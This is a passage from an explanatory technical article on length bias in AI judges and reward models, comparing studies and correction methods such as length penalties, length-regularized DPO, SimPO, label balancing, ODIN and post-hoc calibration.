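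Soumik tested five judges with a plain prompt and with several more elaborate ones. For the most elaborate, Soumik told the judges to reason step by step and score the answers on five criteria, including completeness and depth of reasoning, and showed them each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Expansion bias, plain prompt | Expansion bias, elaborate prompt | Truncation accuracy, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
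| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 come closest to judging by quality, since they recognized the complete answers but didn't favor filler. The other three favored the expansions. Soumik writes that these three favor length regardless of content, but the numbers don't support a claim that strong. A judge that chose only by length would score close to +1, and none did. Their results fit a judge that responds to quality but also has some length bias, like the one in the cyclist example. They also fit a judge that has no length bias and rated the elaboration as helpful, and Soumik collected no human votes on these pairs that could rule this out.

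The elaborate prompt increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. For Claude Sonnet 4, it also raised agreement with human votes on a separate benchmark from 58% to 69.5%. Perhaps scoring completeness and depth leads a judge to favor expanded answers, or perhaps the human voters also prefer longer ones. A bias measurement applies to a specific combination of judge and prompt, so a developer who changes the prompt needs to measure the bias again.

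These figures are rough. With 50 pairs and few ties, the 95% margin of error on an expansion bias near zero is about ±0.28, which is too wide to establish that Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter answers. With 25 truncation pairs, the gap between 0.88 and 1.00 is three verdicts. The expansion pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 the supposed expansion came out shorter than the base answer. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, so the "longer" answer in those 16 is the original, with no added filler. The tests ran between April and June 2025, and all five judges are now several generations old.

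### Current judges and padding

More recent judges seem to have the opposite problem. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran padding tests on five AI judges released this year, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their material came from CALM, a benchmark of judge biases. It has 500 math and science questions. For each one, a language model wrote two answers meant to be equally correct and complete, but with one clearer and more coherent than the other. CALM pads the worse answer and checks whether the judge switches to it.

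That design can detect only a preference for padding. A judge biased against padding will still reject the worse answer, and so will look unbiased. Lukassen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the better answer padded. They counted how many verdicts changed, subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt twice, and called a judge biased if it was clearly wrong on more than 5 prompts in 100. All five current judges counted as biased when the better answer was padded. Before the padding, each had chosen the better answer in at least 94% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model in the same study, favored padding instead.

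Every judge had instructions to ignore length, so the penalty is at least a literal failure to follow them. It may still be fair, because the two answers differed in clarity and padding can make a clear answer less clear. If it did, ΔQ is negative and a judge with no length bias would also lower the score. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may change more than the intended property, and they didn't have people verify them. Whether the penalty comes from length itself or from lost clarity, these judges don't need a correction that subtracts further points for padding.

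### Making the weaker answer longer

In expansion pairs, the two answers are supposed to be equally good, and in truncation pairs the better answer is also the longer one. Neither kind of pair makes a judge choose between a better answer and a longer one. The lawyers who took part in *JudgmentBench* faced that choice in a follow-up experiment.

In the original study, the lawyers compared model-written legal documents of excellent, good and intermediate quality, and the better document was nearly always the longer one. To break the link, the researchers kept each excellent document and had the same model write the weaker one again, with the same quality instructions and a new target length:

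new length = 2 × (length of excellent document) − (length of original weaker document)

This reverses the gap in word count. If the complete answer to the cyclist's question has 60 words and the short one has 30, the new version of the short answer should have 90. The median excellent document was about twice as long as the intermediate one for the same task, so the typical replacement was about one and a half times as long as the excellent document. The researchers accepted the first complete draft within 5% of the target length if it was longer than the excellent document.

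Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs. Each lawyer judged pairs whose original versions they had already judged, with the two documents shown in random order.

| Comparison | Pairs | Excellent document wins, original lengths | Excellent document wins, reversed lengths | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent vs. intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 31.7 (14.6 to 46.9) |
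| Excellent vs. good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 19.2 (4.3 to 33.8) |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 26.7 (11.3 to 41.1) |

After the reversal, the lawyers chose the supposedly weaker document more often than not.

The researchers summarize the change with a simple model. Q is the advantage that the excellent document has for reasons other than length, and L is the advantage of being the longer document, both in percentage points. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of L and nothing else:

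before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Half the difference between the two win rates gives L = 13.3. Their average is 57.0, which gives Q = 7.0. About 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance is therefore associated with length. The 95% intervals run from 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and from 0.7 to 13.2 for Q. The share associated with length could be as low as 44% or as high as 94%. These intervals account for differences between lawyers, but comparisons within the same task may also be related, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

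The researchers say that the decomposition can't separate bias from substance, so L can't be read as the lawyers' length bias alone. The longer replacement may contain more useful analysis, and regenerating it may have changed its quality in other ways. In the cyclist example, a model asked for 90 words could fill them with encouragement or mention the thorn.

The size of this problem is easy to work out. Suppose the new text improves the weaker document enough to be worth g percentage points. The win rate after the reversal is then 50 + Q − g − L, and solving the two equations again gives

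L = (26.7 − g) / 2

If g is zero, L is 13.3, as in the original model. If the extra analysis is worth 10 points, L falls to 8.3 and Q rises to 12.0. If it is worth 26.7 points, there is no length bias. A model that has to triple the length of a document may also repeat itself, which makes g negative and the length bias larger than 13.3. The same win rates fit all of these values of g.

Other results from the same study help show which reading is more plausible, but they don't settle the question. In the original comparisons, the lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to choose between two documents, a speed that the researchers say may partly reflect shortcuts such as favoring the longer one. The size of the length gap made little difference. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality document in 64.0% of comparisons where the gap was smallest (up to 337 words) and in 65.7% where it was largest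 (962 words or more). This is compatible with a rule of thumb that the longer document is more thorough, and harder to explain if every extra paragraph added value. But the documents with the largest gaps came from different tasks, so this comparison is also observational.

The symmetric model assumes that being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts. The reversal preserved the gap in words but not in proportion, since the weaker document went from half the length of the excellent one to one and a half times its length. If lawyers respond to proportions, the reversal was too mild and L is an underestimate. If they notice only which document is longer, as the weak effect of gap size suggests, the assumption is safer.

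### What the experiments can identify

All these experiments observe a·ΔQ + b·ΔL, but they differ in how much quality changes with the length, and in who is judging.

| Comparison | Judge | Change in quality with the added words | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long vs. short rewrite (Reber and colleagues) | Reward models | Small if GPT-4o adds and drops little content | The effect of length as GPT-4o produces it |
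| Expansion pairs (Soumik) | AI judges | Near zero by design, but unverified | Whether the judge rewards filler |
| Truncation pairs (Soumik) | AI judges | Large and positive | Whether the judge prefers a fuller, longer answer |
| Length reversal (*JudgmentBench*) | Lawyers | Unknown | The combined effect of extra length and whatever it contains |

RATE and the expansion pairs come nearest to measuring length bias itself, because they most closely resemble the comparison between the cyclist's short and padded answers. Truncation pairs resemble the comparison between the short answer and the complete one. They are useful for checking a length correction, because a judge that no longer prefers the complete answer after the correction has become worse at recognizing the better answer.

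The length reversal instead tests how judges respond to the longer text that a model actually writes. For some purposes, this may be more useful to a developer, because a policy under pressure to write more won't hold its content fixed. JudgmentBench indicates that extra length can overcome a difference in intended quality, but it doesn't show how much of the judges' response to length a developer should remove.

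Other lawyers could close that gap, at some expense, by listing the useful points in each regenerated document and in the version it replaced before anyone judges the pairs. For pairs in which the new version makes no additional points, g would be close to zero or negative, and L could be read as length bias or as a lower bound on it. The same check would improve the other experiments, which mostly rely on instructing the rewriting model to keep content fixed.

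The results vary too much to give a single estimate of length bias. The reward models showed much less bias than naive comparisons suggested. Three of the five AI judges from 2025 favored filler, while the judges from 2026 penalized it. Lawyers often chose longer documents over ones meant to be better. A correction fitted to one of these judges could be the wrong size for another, and could have the wrong sign for the newest ones.

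## How penalties and normalization act on a complete answer

A developer who knows the size of a judge's length bias must still choose how to remove it. The common corrections penalize each token, change the training loss, average over tokens, discard training pairs, or remove the length trend from a reward model. The cyclist's three answers can test all of them. The judge with a mild length preference scores the padded answer 0.3 points higher than the short one, and the complete answer 2.3 points higher than the short one. A correction that removed only bias would score the padded and short answers equally and the complete answer 2 points higher.

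### A fixed price per token

A linear penalty subtracts an amount proportional to length:

corrected reward = reward − λ · (tokens / 100)

Suppose a complete answer is 150 tokens longer than a rival and scores 5 points higher. At λ = 4, the penalty for the extra length is 6 points, so the complete answer ends up 1 point behind. By the Bradley-Terry formula, judges prefer the complete answer 99% of the time, but its corrected score corresponds to a win rate of 27%. The two answers tie at λ = 3.33. If length bias accounts for 1 of the 5 points, the right λ is 0.67, and any λ between 0.67 and 3.33 still ranks the complete answer first but undervalues its content.

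In effect, λ is the number of points that every extra 100 tokens must earn. Padding earns only what the judge's length bias gives it, so a λ just above the bias is enough to make padding unprofitable. Raising λ further only takes credit away from content. For the cyclist's question, the scores relative to the short answer are:

| Cost of 30 extra words | Padded answer | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|
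| 0 | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| 0.3 | 0 | +2.0 |
| 1.3 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| 2.5 | −2.2 | −0.2 |

The complete answer stays 2 points above the padded one in every row because they are equally long, but it could lose to the short answer. Less valuable details are at risk before the thorn is. For example, a 30-word tip about inflating the new tube slightly so that it doesn't twist might be worth 0.8 points. With a penalty of 1.3, including the tip changes the answer's score by 0.8 + 0.3 − 1.3 = −0.2. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of including the tip by about one seventh, whereas the fair score would have multiplied them by about 3,000.

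A linear penalty removes length bias and nothing else if the judge's bias is the same number of points per token for every question and every length, and λ equals that number.

Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty that adjusts automatically to the spread of the rewards. They added (1 − length/N)·σ to the reward, where N is a maximum length and σ is here the recent standard deviation of rewards. On two of their three datasets, training failed because the reward never rose. On RLCD, the dialogue data, the penalty worked as intended, and answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94. But simulated annotators preferred the penalized policy to ordinary PPO only 44% of the time. Those annotators may have had a length bias too, so this result doesn't establish that the shorter answers were worse.

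A fixed length penalty has worked better for correcting reward models after training. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) subtracted 0.001 points per character from the scores of 33 reward models. The models' average score on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, rose by 2.18 points. This penalty was the best of the ten they tried.

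The same length penalty had very different effects on different models. One model's scores were spread over hundreds of points, so the penalty was negligible and the correlation between score and length stayed at 0.31. For NCSOFT's debiased model, the correlation was already close to zero (−0.04), and the penalty lowered it to −0.30. Putting all the models' scores on a common scale before applying the penalty raised the average gain to 2.75, but a model without length bias still receives the full penalty.

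### The same price inside DPO

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract a penalty. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the penalty into the objective from which DPO is derived:

maximize the average of r(x, y) − α|y| − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here |y| is the answer's length in tokens and α is the price of one token. The best policy has the same form as before, with r − α|y| in place of r:

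π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x)

Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + α|y| + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry formula needs the difference between the winner's reward and the loser's. Z(x) cancels again, but the lengths don't, so the loss becomes

loss = −log σ( u + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

where u is the quantity inside the ordinary DPO loss, y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one. The new term has the same position as the bias term that Ferrara and colleagues later learned from data, but here the developer chooses its size in advance and it grows with the length gap.

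Each update has a weight of σ(−u − α(|y_w| − |y_l|)), so, as with Ferrara and colleagues' term, it is weaker when the longer answer wins and stronger when the shorter one does. With α at 0.01, one of the values Park and colleagues used, and a gap of 100 tokens, the weight for an untrained policy is 0.27 if the longer answer won and 0.73 if the shorter one did, instead of 0.5 in both cases. Park and colleagues describe this as a separate learning rate for each example.

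The formula depends on the two lengths but not on why the longer answer won, so a win for the complete answer gets the same reduced weight as a win for the padded one. In the example with 150 extra tokens, λ = 4 corresponds to α = 0.04, and the extra term is 6. A label favoring the complete answer then has a weight of 0.0025, and a label favoring the shorter one has a weight of 0.9975. Out of 1,000 judgments of this pair, about 993 favor the complete answer, but the other seven have almost three times as much total weight. Training settles at u = 5 − 6 = −1, the same result as with the penalty. Real datasets often have only one label per pair, so training would seldom directly disfavor the complete answer. Its win would contribute almost nothing, while wins by shorter answers shaped the policy.

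Like the linear penalty, the method removes only bias if each extra token has the same undeserved value everywhere and α equals that value.

Park and colleagues tested the length penalty on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using Anthropic's dialogue data and summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred dialogue answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The penalty brought lengths much closer to those of the starting model. With GPT-4 as the judge, win rates rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The penalized runs did better than ordinary runs of similar length, which had stayed short because of a high β, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. Penalizing length was therefore a better way to keep answers short than using a high β to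 hold the whole policy near its starting point.

The penalty did not remove length from the reward DPO implicitly learns, β log [π/π₀]. This reward correlated little with length on answers in the dataset, but on answers the trained policies generated, length explained 30 to 46% of its variance, even in runs with the penalty. The penalty applies to the pairs in the dataset and doesn't determine the implicit reward for much longer answers.

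*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) retested length-regularized DPO in four setups with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which estimates how often an AI judge would prefer a model's answers to a baseline's if both were equally long. On this measure, length-regularized DPO scored between 0.6 points lower and 2.3 points higher than ordinary DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it scored 3 to 6 points lower in three setups and slightly higher in the fourth. The lower scores could be due to missing working steps, but GSM8K scores varied widely across all the training methods in the study.

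### Averaging over tokens

Meng and colleagues' own method, SimPO, uses a different idea. It drops the reference model and uses the policy's average log-probability per token as the reward:

reward = (β/|y|) · log π(y|x)

loss = −log σ( reward of winner − reward of loser − γ )

Here γ is a margin by which the winner should lead. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on training for mathematical reasoning, describes SimPO as one of the most popular preference optimization methods and explains the division by length as a way to stop the model from writing longer but worse answers. Raheja and Pochhi similarly write that the division addresses verbosity bias. The division works differently from a penalty, although both descriptions make it sound like one.

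A language model assigns each token a probability, and the log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens. Every term is negative or zero, so longer answers usually have lower totals. Here are some invented figures for the cyclist's answers, counting each word as a token:

| Answer | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30 | −30 | −1.0 |
| Complete | 60 | −66 | −1.1 |
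| Padded | 60 | −42 | −0.7 |

Without the division by length, the reward would be β times the total log-probability. If the complete answer is preferred, its reward starts 36 below the short answer's. The update weight is then close to 1, and training closes the gap by making a long text much more probable. If the short answer is preferred, its reward is already 36 higher, so the update weight is close to 0 and the policy learns almost nothing from the pair. With averages, β = 2 and γ = 1.6, the two weights are 0.86 and 0.80, so the policy learns from both kinds of pair.

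Meng and colleagues found that their models produced long, repetitive text without the division by length. For these models, the rank correlation between average log-probability and length was 0.82, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. On AlpacaEval, removing the division lowered the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9% in one setup and from 32.1% to 19.1% in another. DPO partly avoids the problem because it divides by the reference model's probability, which is also lower for longer texts.

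The average measures how predictable the text is. In the table, the padded answer has the highest average because stock phrases are easy to predict, and the complete answer has the lowest because thorns and glass splinters are harder to predict. An extra sentence raises the average if it is more predictable than the rest of the answer and lowers it otherwise. A penalty subtracts the same amount for a sentence of filler as for an equally long warning about thorns. In SimPO, the labels still decide which answer's average should rise, so the padded answer isn't preferred just because its average starts higher. But nothing in the loss offsets the 0.3 points that the judge gives for extra words. If the padded answer beats the short one in 57% of comparisons, SimPO trains on those wins just as it trains on wins for the complete answer.

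Dividing by length also changes the weight of each token in the update. In DPO, every token in an answer has the same weight, so long answers produce larger updates. In SimPO, each token has a weight of 1/60 in the 60-token complete answer and 1/30 in the 30-token short one. Both answers begin "Take the wheel off, lever one side of the tire over the rim". When the complete answer wins, DPO's updates to these shared words cancel. SimPO raises their probability with a weight of 1/60 and lowers it with a weight of 1/30, so the shared opening becomes slightly less likely. The thorn step appears only in the complete answer, so its probability still rises.

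SimPO therefore removes bias and nothing else if the labels have no length bias and the only distortion comes from adding up log-probabilities. It isn't designed to shorten answers, and it doesn't do so consistently. Its answers on AlpacaEval were 26% longer than DPO's in one setup and slightly shorter in another. Its length-controlled win rate beat DPO's by 3.8 to 6.4 points across the four setups. These were strong results in 2024, but they are evidence for the whole training objective rather than for length normalization alone, since SimPO also adds the margin and drops the reference model.

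### Balancing the labels

Developers can also change the training data instead of the loss. Singhal and colleagues grouped their training pairs by the difference in length between the two answers, in bins 10 tokens wide. They then discarded surplus pairs at random so that longer and shorter answers won equally often in each bin.

Suppose the judge compares the complete answer and the padded answer with the short one 100 times each. The complete answer wins 91 comparisons and the padded one wins 57, so the longer answer wins 148 times in total and the shorter one 52 times. Balancing keeps 52 of those 148 wins, or 35%, chosen at random.

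| Comparison with the short answer | Wins before | Wins and losses after | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | 91 of 100 | 32 and 9 | 78% |
| Padded answer | 57 of 100 | 20 and 43 | 32% |

A reward model that fits the balanced data will score the complete answer about 1.3 points above the short one and the padded answer about 0.8 below it. Keeping 35% of the longer answers' wins has the same effect as subtracting log(148/52), or about 1.05 points, from every answer that is 30 words longer. Balancing therefore also penalizes length, although the loss contains no penalty term. The penalty can differ from bin to bin, and the data determine the size that makes length useless for predicting the winner.

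This removes bias and nothing else if longer and shorter answers deserve to win equally often at every length difference. In the cyclist's data they don't, because half of the long answers contain an extra step.

Balancing worked best on Stack, the dataset of technical questions. The policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 before training and 257 after ordinary PPO, and simulated annotators preferred its answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. A bias toward length can't explain a preference for the shorter answers, so this is good evidence that the policy had improved in other ways. Balancing worked less well elsewhere, and on RLCD the reward model's correlation with length barely fell.

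### Removing the length trend from a reward model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, kept all the labels and changed the reward model instead. A reward model usually ends in a single linear layer, or head, that turns the network's internal features into a score. ODIN has two heads, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L), and their sum has to predict the judge's choices:

ranking loss = −log σ( [r_Q(A) + r_L(A)] − [r_Q(B) + r_L(B)] )

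A second term pushes the two heads apart:

length loss = |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

This loss is lowest when the quality head is uncorrelated with length and the length head is perfectly correlated with it. Another term keeps the two heads' weights perpendicular so that they use different features. After training, the developers discard the length head and use only r_Q to train the policy.

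For the cyclist's answers, the two heads can satisfy every term. The length head gives both long answers 1.3 points more than the short one. The quality head puts the complete answer 1 point above the short one and the padded answer 1 point below it. The sums are 2.3 and 0.3, as the labels imply. But half of the credit for the thorn is now in the length head, which the developers discard. The result is the same as with a penalty of 1.3 points, because the average quality score of the long answers must equal that of the short one.

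ODIN removes only bias if true quality is uncorrelated with length in the training data. Even then, Chen and colleagues computed the correlation over a batch containing many questions, not among answers to the same question. Suppose one question has answers of 30 and 60 words, another has answers of 130 and 160 words, and both start with the same pair of scores, with the longer answer 2.3 points ahead. Lowering both scores for the second question by 0.69 brings the correlation over all four answers to zero. The ranking loss doesn't change, because it depends only on score differences within a question, and each longer answer still leads by 2.3 points. The batch correlation can therefore be zero when ODIN has removed too much of the length preference, too little, or none of it.

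Chen and colleagues trained ODIN on the OpenAssistant conversations, where the preferred answer was the longer one in 66% of test pairs.

| | Ordinary reward model | ODIN's quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score and length | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Accuracy on all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

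The correction hardly changed overall accuracy, so the ordinary model's strong dependence on length had contributed little to it. The corrected model made more mistakes when people preferred the longer answer and fewer when they preferred the shorter one. Some of the new mistakes may involve complete answers that lost deserved credit, but these can't be identified from the labels.

The researchers then trained policies with ODIN and with an ordinary reward model plus a linear penalty, and compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths. Eight college students, judging answers to 60 prompts per comparison, preferred the ODIN policies in every comparison. Matching the lengths makes this a fairer test than a raw win rate. However, the researchers asked the students to consider "Efficiency and Brevity", and had fewer training runs with the penalty from which to choose the best policy.

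Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration removes the trend without any retraining. They assume that a reward model's score is the sum of a true score and a bias that depends only on length:

score = true score + bias(length)

One calibration method estimates the bias at a given length by averaging the scores of answers of similar length. A more refined version fits a straight line to the scores around each length, giving more weight to answers closer in length and less to outliers, and joins the fitted values into a smooth curve. Subtracting the curve's value at an answer's length from its original score gives the calibrated score. Unlike a linear penalty, the curve adapts to the model's scale and can level off or change direction. Processing 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

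The method explicitly assumes that answers of any two lengths have the same true score on average. If that holds, the whole fitted trend is bias. The bias must also change smoothly with length, and there must be enough answers at each length to estimate it. The cyclist's answers violate the assumption, so fitting the curve to these three answers alone would take 1.3 points from both long answers, as ODIN does. In practice, the curve is fitted to thousands of answers to different questions, and the cyclist's answers lose the average score difference associated with 30 words across all of them.

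Calibration raised the 33 reward models' RewardBench scores by 2.93 points on average, or 3.11 when Huang and colleagues applied the linear penalty first. Part of this gain comes from RewardBench itself, where always picking the shorter answer scores 60%, so a correction that favors short answers has an advantage. Subtracting 1.4 times the fitted trend increased the average gain to 3.14 points. The linear penalty on a common scale alone gained 2.75 points, so the flexible curve added little.

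Huang and colleagues also trained policies with DPO, using the calibrated scores to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, with the average number of characters per answer in parentheses.

| Policy and reward model | Original scores | Linear penalty | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8% (2,404) | 50.0% (1,989) | 51.4% (1,867) |
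| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0% (2,438) | 48.4% (1,996) | 50.5% (1,858) |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8% (2,365) | 67.5% (1,491) | 69.5% (1,798) |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2% (2,106) | 66.3% (1,426) | 70.5% (1,780) |

Calibration won in all four cases. With Gemma, its answers were longer than those the penalty produced, which suggests that the fixed penalty was too large there. Average results on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning were also 0.9 to 3 points higher than with the original scores, though still below those of the models before DPO. These benchmarks don't adjust for length, so they are further evidence that calibration did not damage the models' general abilities, but they don't measure whether open-ended answers became less complete.

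The researchers acknowledge that their assumption can fail, for example when every prompt in a set asks for a concise answer. They suggest multiplying the fitted trend by a constant before subtracting it. For the cyclist's question, the right constant would be 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23, but finding it requires knowing how much of the trend is bias.

### Correcting the labels or the objective

The penalty per token in length-regularized DPO is a number that a developer can inspect, change and test on the same data. A correction to the labels is harder to see and undo. Balancing discarded 96 of the 200 judgments in the cyclist's dataset, and a developer can't tell from the remaining 104 that the complete answer originally won 91% of the time. However, corrected labels work with any training method, including those that can't accommodate a length term.

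When labels come from a reward model, a correction also either leaves a label unchanged or reverses it. Suppose a policy has written only two answers, the short one and the one with the tip about inflating the tube, and the tip puts its answer 1.1 points ahead. A correction of 1 point leaves the label unchanged, but a correction of 1.3 points reverses it. DPO then treats the answer with the tip like any other rejected answer and makes it less likely. A margin in the loss instead changes the strength of the update gradually, and if the label is right, the update still favors the better answer, however weakly.

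Using both kinds of correction can penalize the same length twice. If a developer balances the data and then trains with a length penalty fitted to the original data, the complete answer loses about 1.05 points through the labels and 1.3 through the objective. The total exceeds its 2.3-point lead, so it ends up slightly behind the short answer. Huang and colleagues combined a penalty with calibration but avoided this problem by fitting the trend to the scores after subtracting the penalty.

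Labels become more important when training runs in rounds, with the policy writing new answers each time and a model labeling them. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, found that the policy drifts toward the features the labeler favors, and that the drift accumulates from round to round. Their method has no length term. They used GPT-4o to infer which features, such as conciseness or informativeness, had decided each human judgment, and trained a classifier to predict those features for new questions. They then kept the mix of features the same as in the human data and wrote the predicted features into the policy's instructions. This reduced the growth of length bias, although the method was not designed to do so. The length-controlled win rate rose 7.66 points from the starting model's, 2.11 points more than with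 ordinary DPO in rounds.

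## Evidence of overcorrection in reward models and policies

In theory, balancing, penalties and trend removal can all take credit away from a complete answer, but showing that they do so in practice is harder. If a reward model agrees with its labels less often after correction, it may be giving less credit for content, or it may have stopped reproducing the annotators' length bias. The most convincing evidence comes from tests that judge answers by something other than a preference label, such as the solution to a math problem.

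### Four reward models on one dataset

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained four reward models on the human preference labels in WebGPT, each starting from the open chat model Vicuna-7B. One had no length correction, one used balancing, one used ODIN, and one used their own adaptive method. Like ODIN, the adaptive method learns separate scores for quality and length, but it keeps the length score and weights it according to the question.

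| | No correction | Balancing | ODIN | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all test pairs | 62.2% | 59.1% | 57.9% | 63.2% |
| Correlation of score and length | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Errors when the annotator chose the longer answer | 19.5% | 44.3% | 45.1% | 30.5% |
| Errors when the annotator chose the shorter answer | 64.2% | 37.2% | 39.1% | 46.6% |

The uncorrected model got most pairs wrong when the annotator chose the shorter answer, so it was relying too much on length. Balancing and ODIN brought that error rate below 40%, but they more than doubled the errors on pairs where the annotator chose the longer answer. Overall accuracy fell by 3 to 4 points. Bu and colleagues conclude that both methods overcorrect because they suppress the influence of length equally for every question.

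They call a test pair "length-sensitive" if the annotator chose the longer answer, for whatever reason, and "length-neutral" otherwise. The label therefore depends on the annotator's choice and is not a property of the question. If 100 annotators compared the cyclist's complete answer with the short one, 91 of their judgments on the same question would be length-sensitive and nine length-neutral. A pair would also be length-sensitive if the annotator chose the padded answer.

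The test labels come from the same annotators as the training labels, so they may contain the same length bias. In that case, even a perfect correction would lower measured accuracy. Suppose the longer answer is better by 0.2 points in half of all pairs and worse by 0.2 points in the other half, and annotators add 0.3 points for length. The longer answer then leads by 0.5 points in the first half and 0.1 points in the second, so annotators prefer it in 62% and 52% of comparisons, respectively.

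A reward model that learns these scores always picks the longer answer and matches 57% of the labels. A fair reward model picks the better answer and matches only 55%. The fair model also disagrees with the annotators on 46% of the pairs where they chose the longer answer, while the biased model never does. These figures resemble the results for balancing and ODIN, yet here the correction removed exactly the right amount of length bias, so lower accuracy on held-out labels doesn't prove overcorrection.

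The two error rates are more informative when averaged with equal weight, which gives the accuracy each model would have if annotators chose longer and shorter answers equally often. That accuracy is 58.2% without correction, 59.2% with balancing, 57.9% with ODIN and 61.5% with the adaptive method. Balancing and ODIN mostly moved errors from one kind of pair to the other and had little effect on how well the model judged answers overall.

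The adaptive method provides better evidence of overcorrection. Its scores had almost no correlation with length, yet it agreed with the annotators slightly more often than the uncorrected model did. So on these labels, removing the overall correlation doesn't have to reduce accuracy, and balancing and ODIN must have lost something that helps predict people's choices. This could be credit for content, or it could be a length bias that varies from question to question, which the adaptive method can learn.

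The pattern was less consistent in the other setups Bu and colleagues tried. RM-static is a set of dialogues, and Stack contains technical questions.

| Accuracy | No correction | Balancing | ODIN | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-static | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Stack | 60.7% | 54.2% | 54.4% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B as base model | 64.5% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 63.3% |
| Vicuna-13B as base model | 63.3% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 62.9% |

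Balancing and ODIN barely reduced accuracy on RM-static but reduced it by more than 6 points on Stack. The adaptive method always did better than the other two corrections, but it beat the uncorrected model in only one of these four setups. With Vicuna-13B, ODIN reduced accuracy by 4.6 points but reduced the correlation with length only from 0.27 to 0.23. Removing the influence of length can't explain most of that drop. ODIN's additional loss terms may have made the reward model worse.

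### The policies trained on those reward models

Bu and colleagues then used PPO to train a policy on each reward model. They had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers with those of the policy trained without correction, which averaged 261 tokens.

| Policy | Average tokens | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Balancing | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
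| ODIN | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Adaptive | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

The case for overcorrection is strongest for balancing. After training with the balanced reward model, the policy's answers were more than a third shorter than before. Training on a reward unaffected by length should not have shortened them so much unless the original answers contained a lot of padding, and in that case GPT-4o should have rated the shorter answers well. The balanced reward model's scores had a correlation of only −0.11 with length, but a policy can amplify a small preference for either longer or shorter answers.

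GPT-4o may have a length bias, since it favored longer answers when given Soumik's elaborate prompt, and here it was comparing answers of about 125 tokens with answers of about 261. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the policy from before reinforcement learning wrote longer answers than the balanced policy and still lost more heavily.

ODIN's policy nearly tied with the uncorrected policy while using about a fifth fewer tokens, which many developers would consider a success. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts, but its results for each of the two groups of questions are all even percentages, as they would be with 50 prompts per group. If there were 100 prompts in total, the balanced policy's 45 losses to 25 wins would be unlikely to arise by chance, but neither ODIN's narrow loss nor the adaptive method's 37 to 28 win would be clear evidence of a difference.

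Lamparth and colleagues consider the balancing results consistent with overcorrection but not proof of it. A model may become worse because it has started relying on another irrelevant feature, and Bu and colleagues measured only length. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed test set can't distinguish these outcomes in general. They suggest repeating the training with only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction gives a better policy than no correction, the full correction was too large. If every fraction makes the policy worse, the correction removed useful information that length carried. Nobody has yet run this test on balancing or ODIN.

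### Reward models that choose a short wrong answer

Fein and colleagues avoided biased labels by using grade-school math, where the solution determines which answer is better. An 8-billion-parameter language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect answer. They then had the same model make the correct answer more verbose. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words, the concise correct ones 171, and the verbose correct ones 477.

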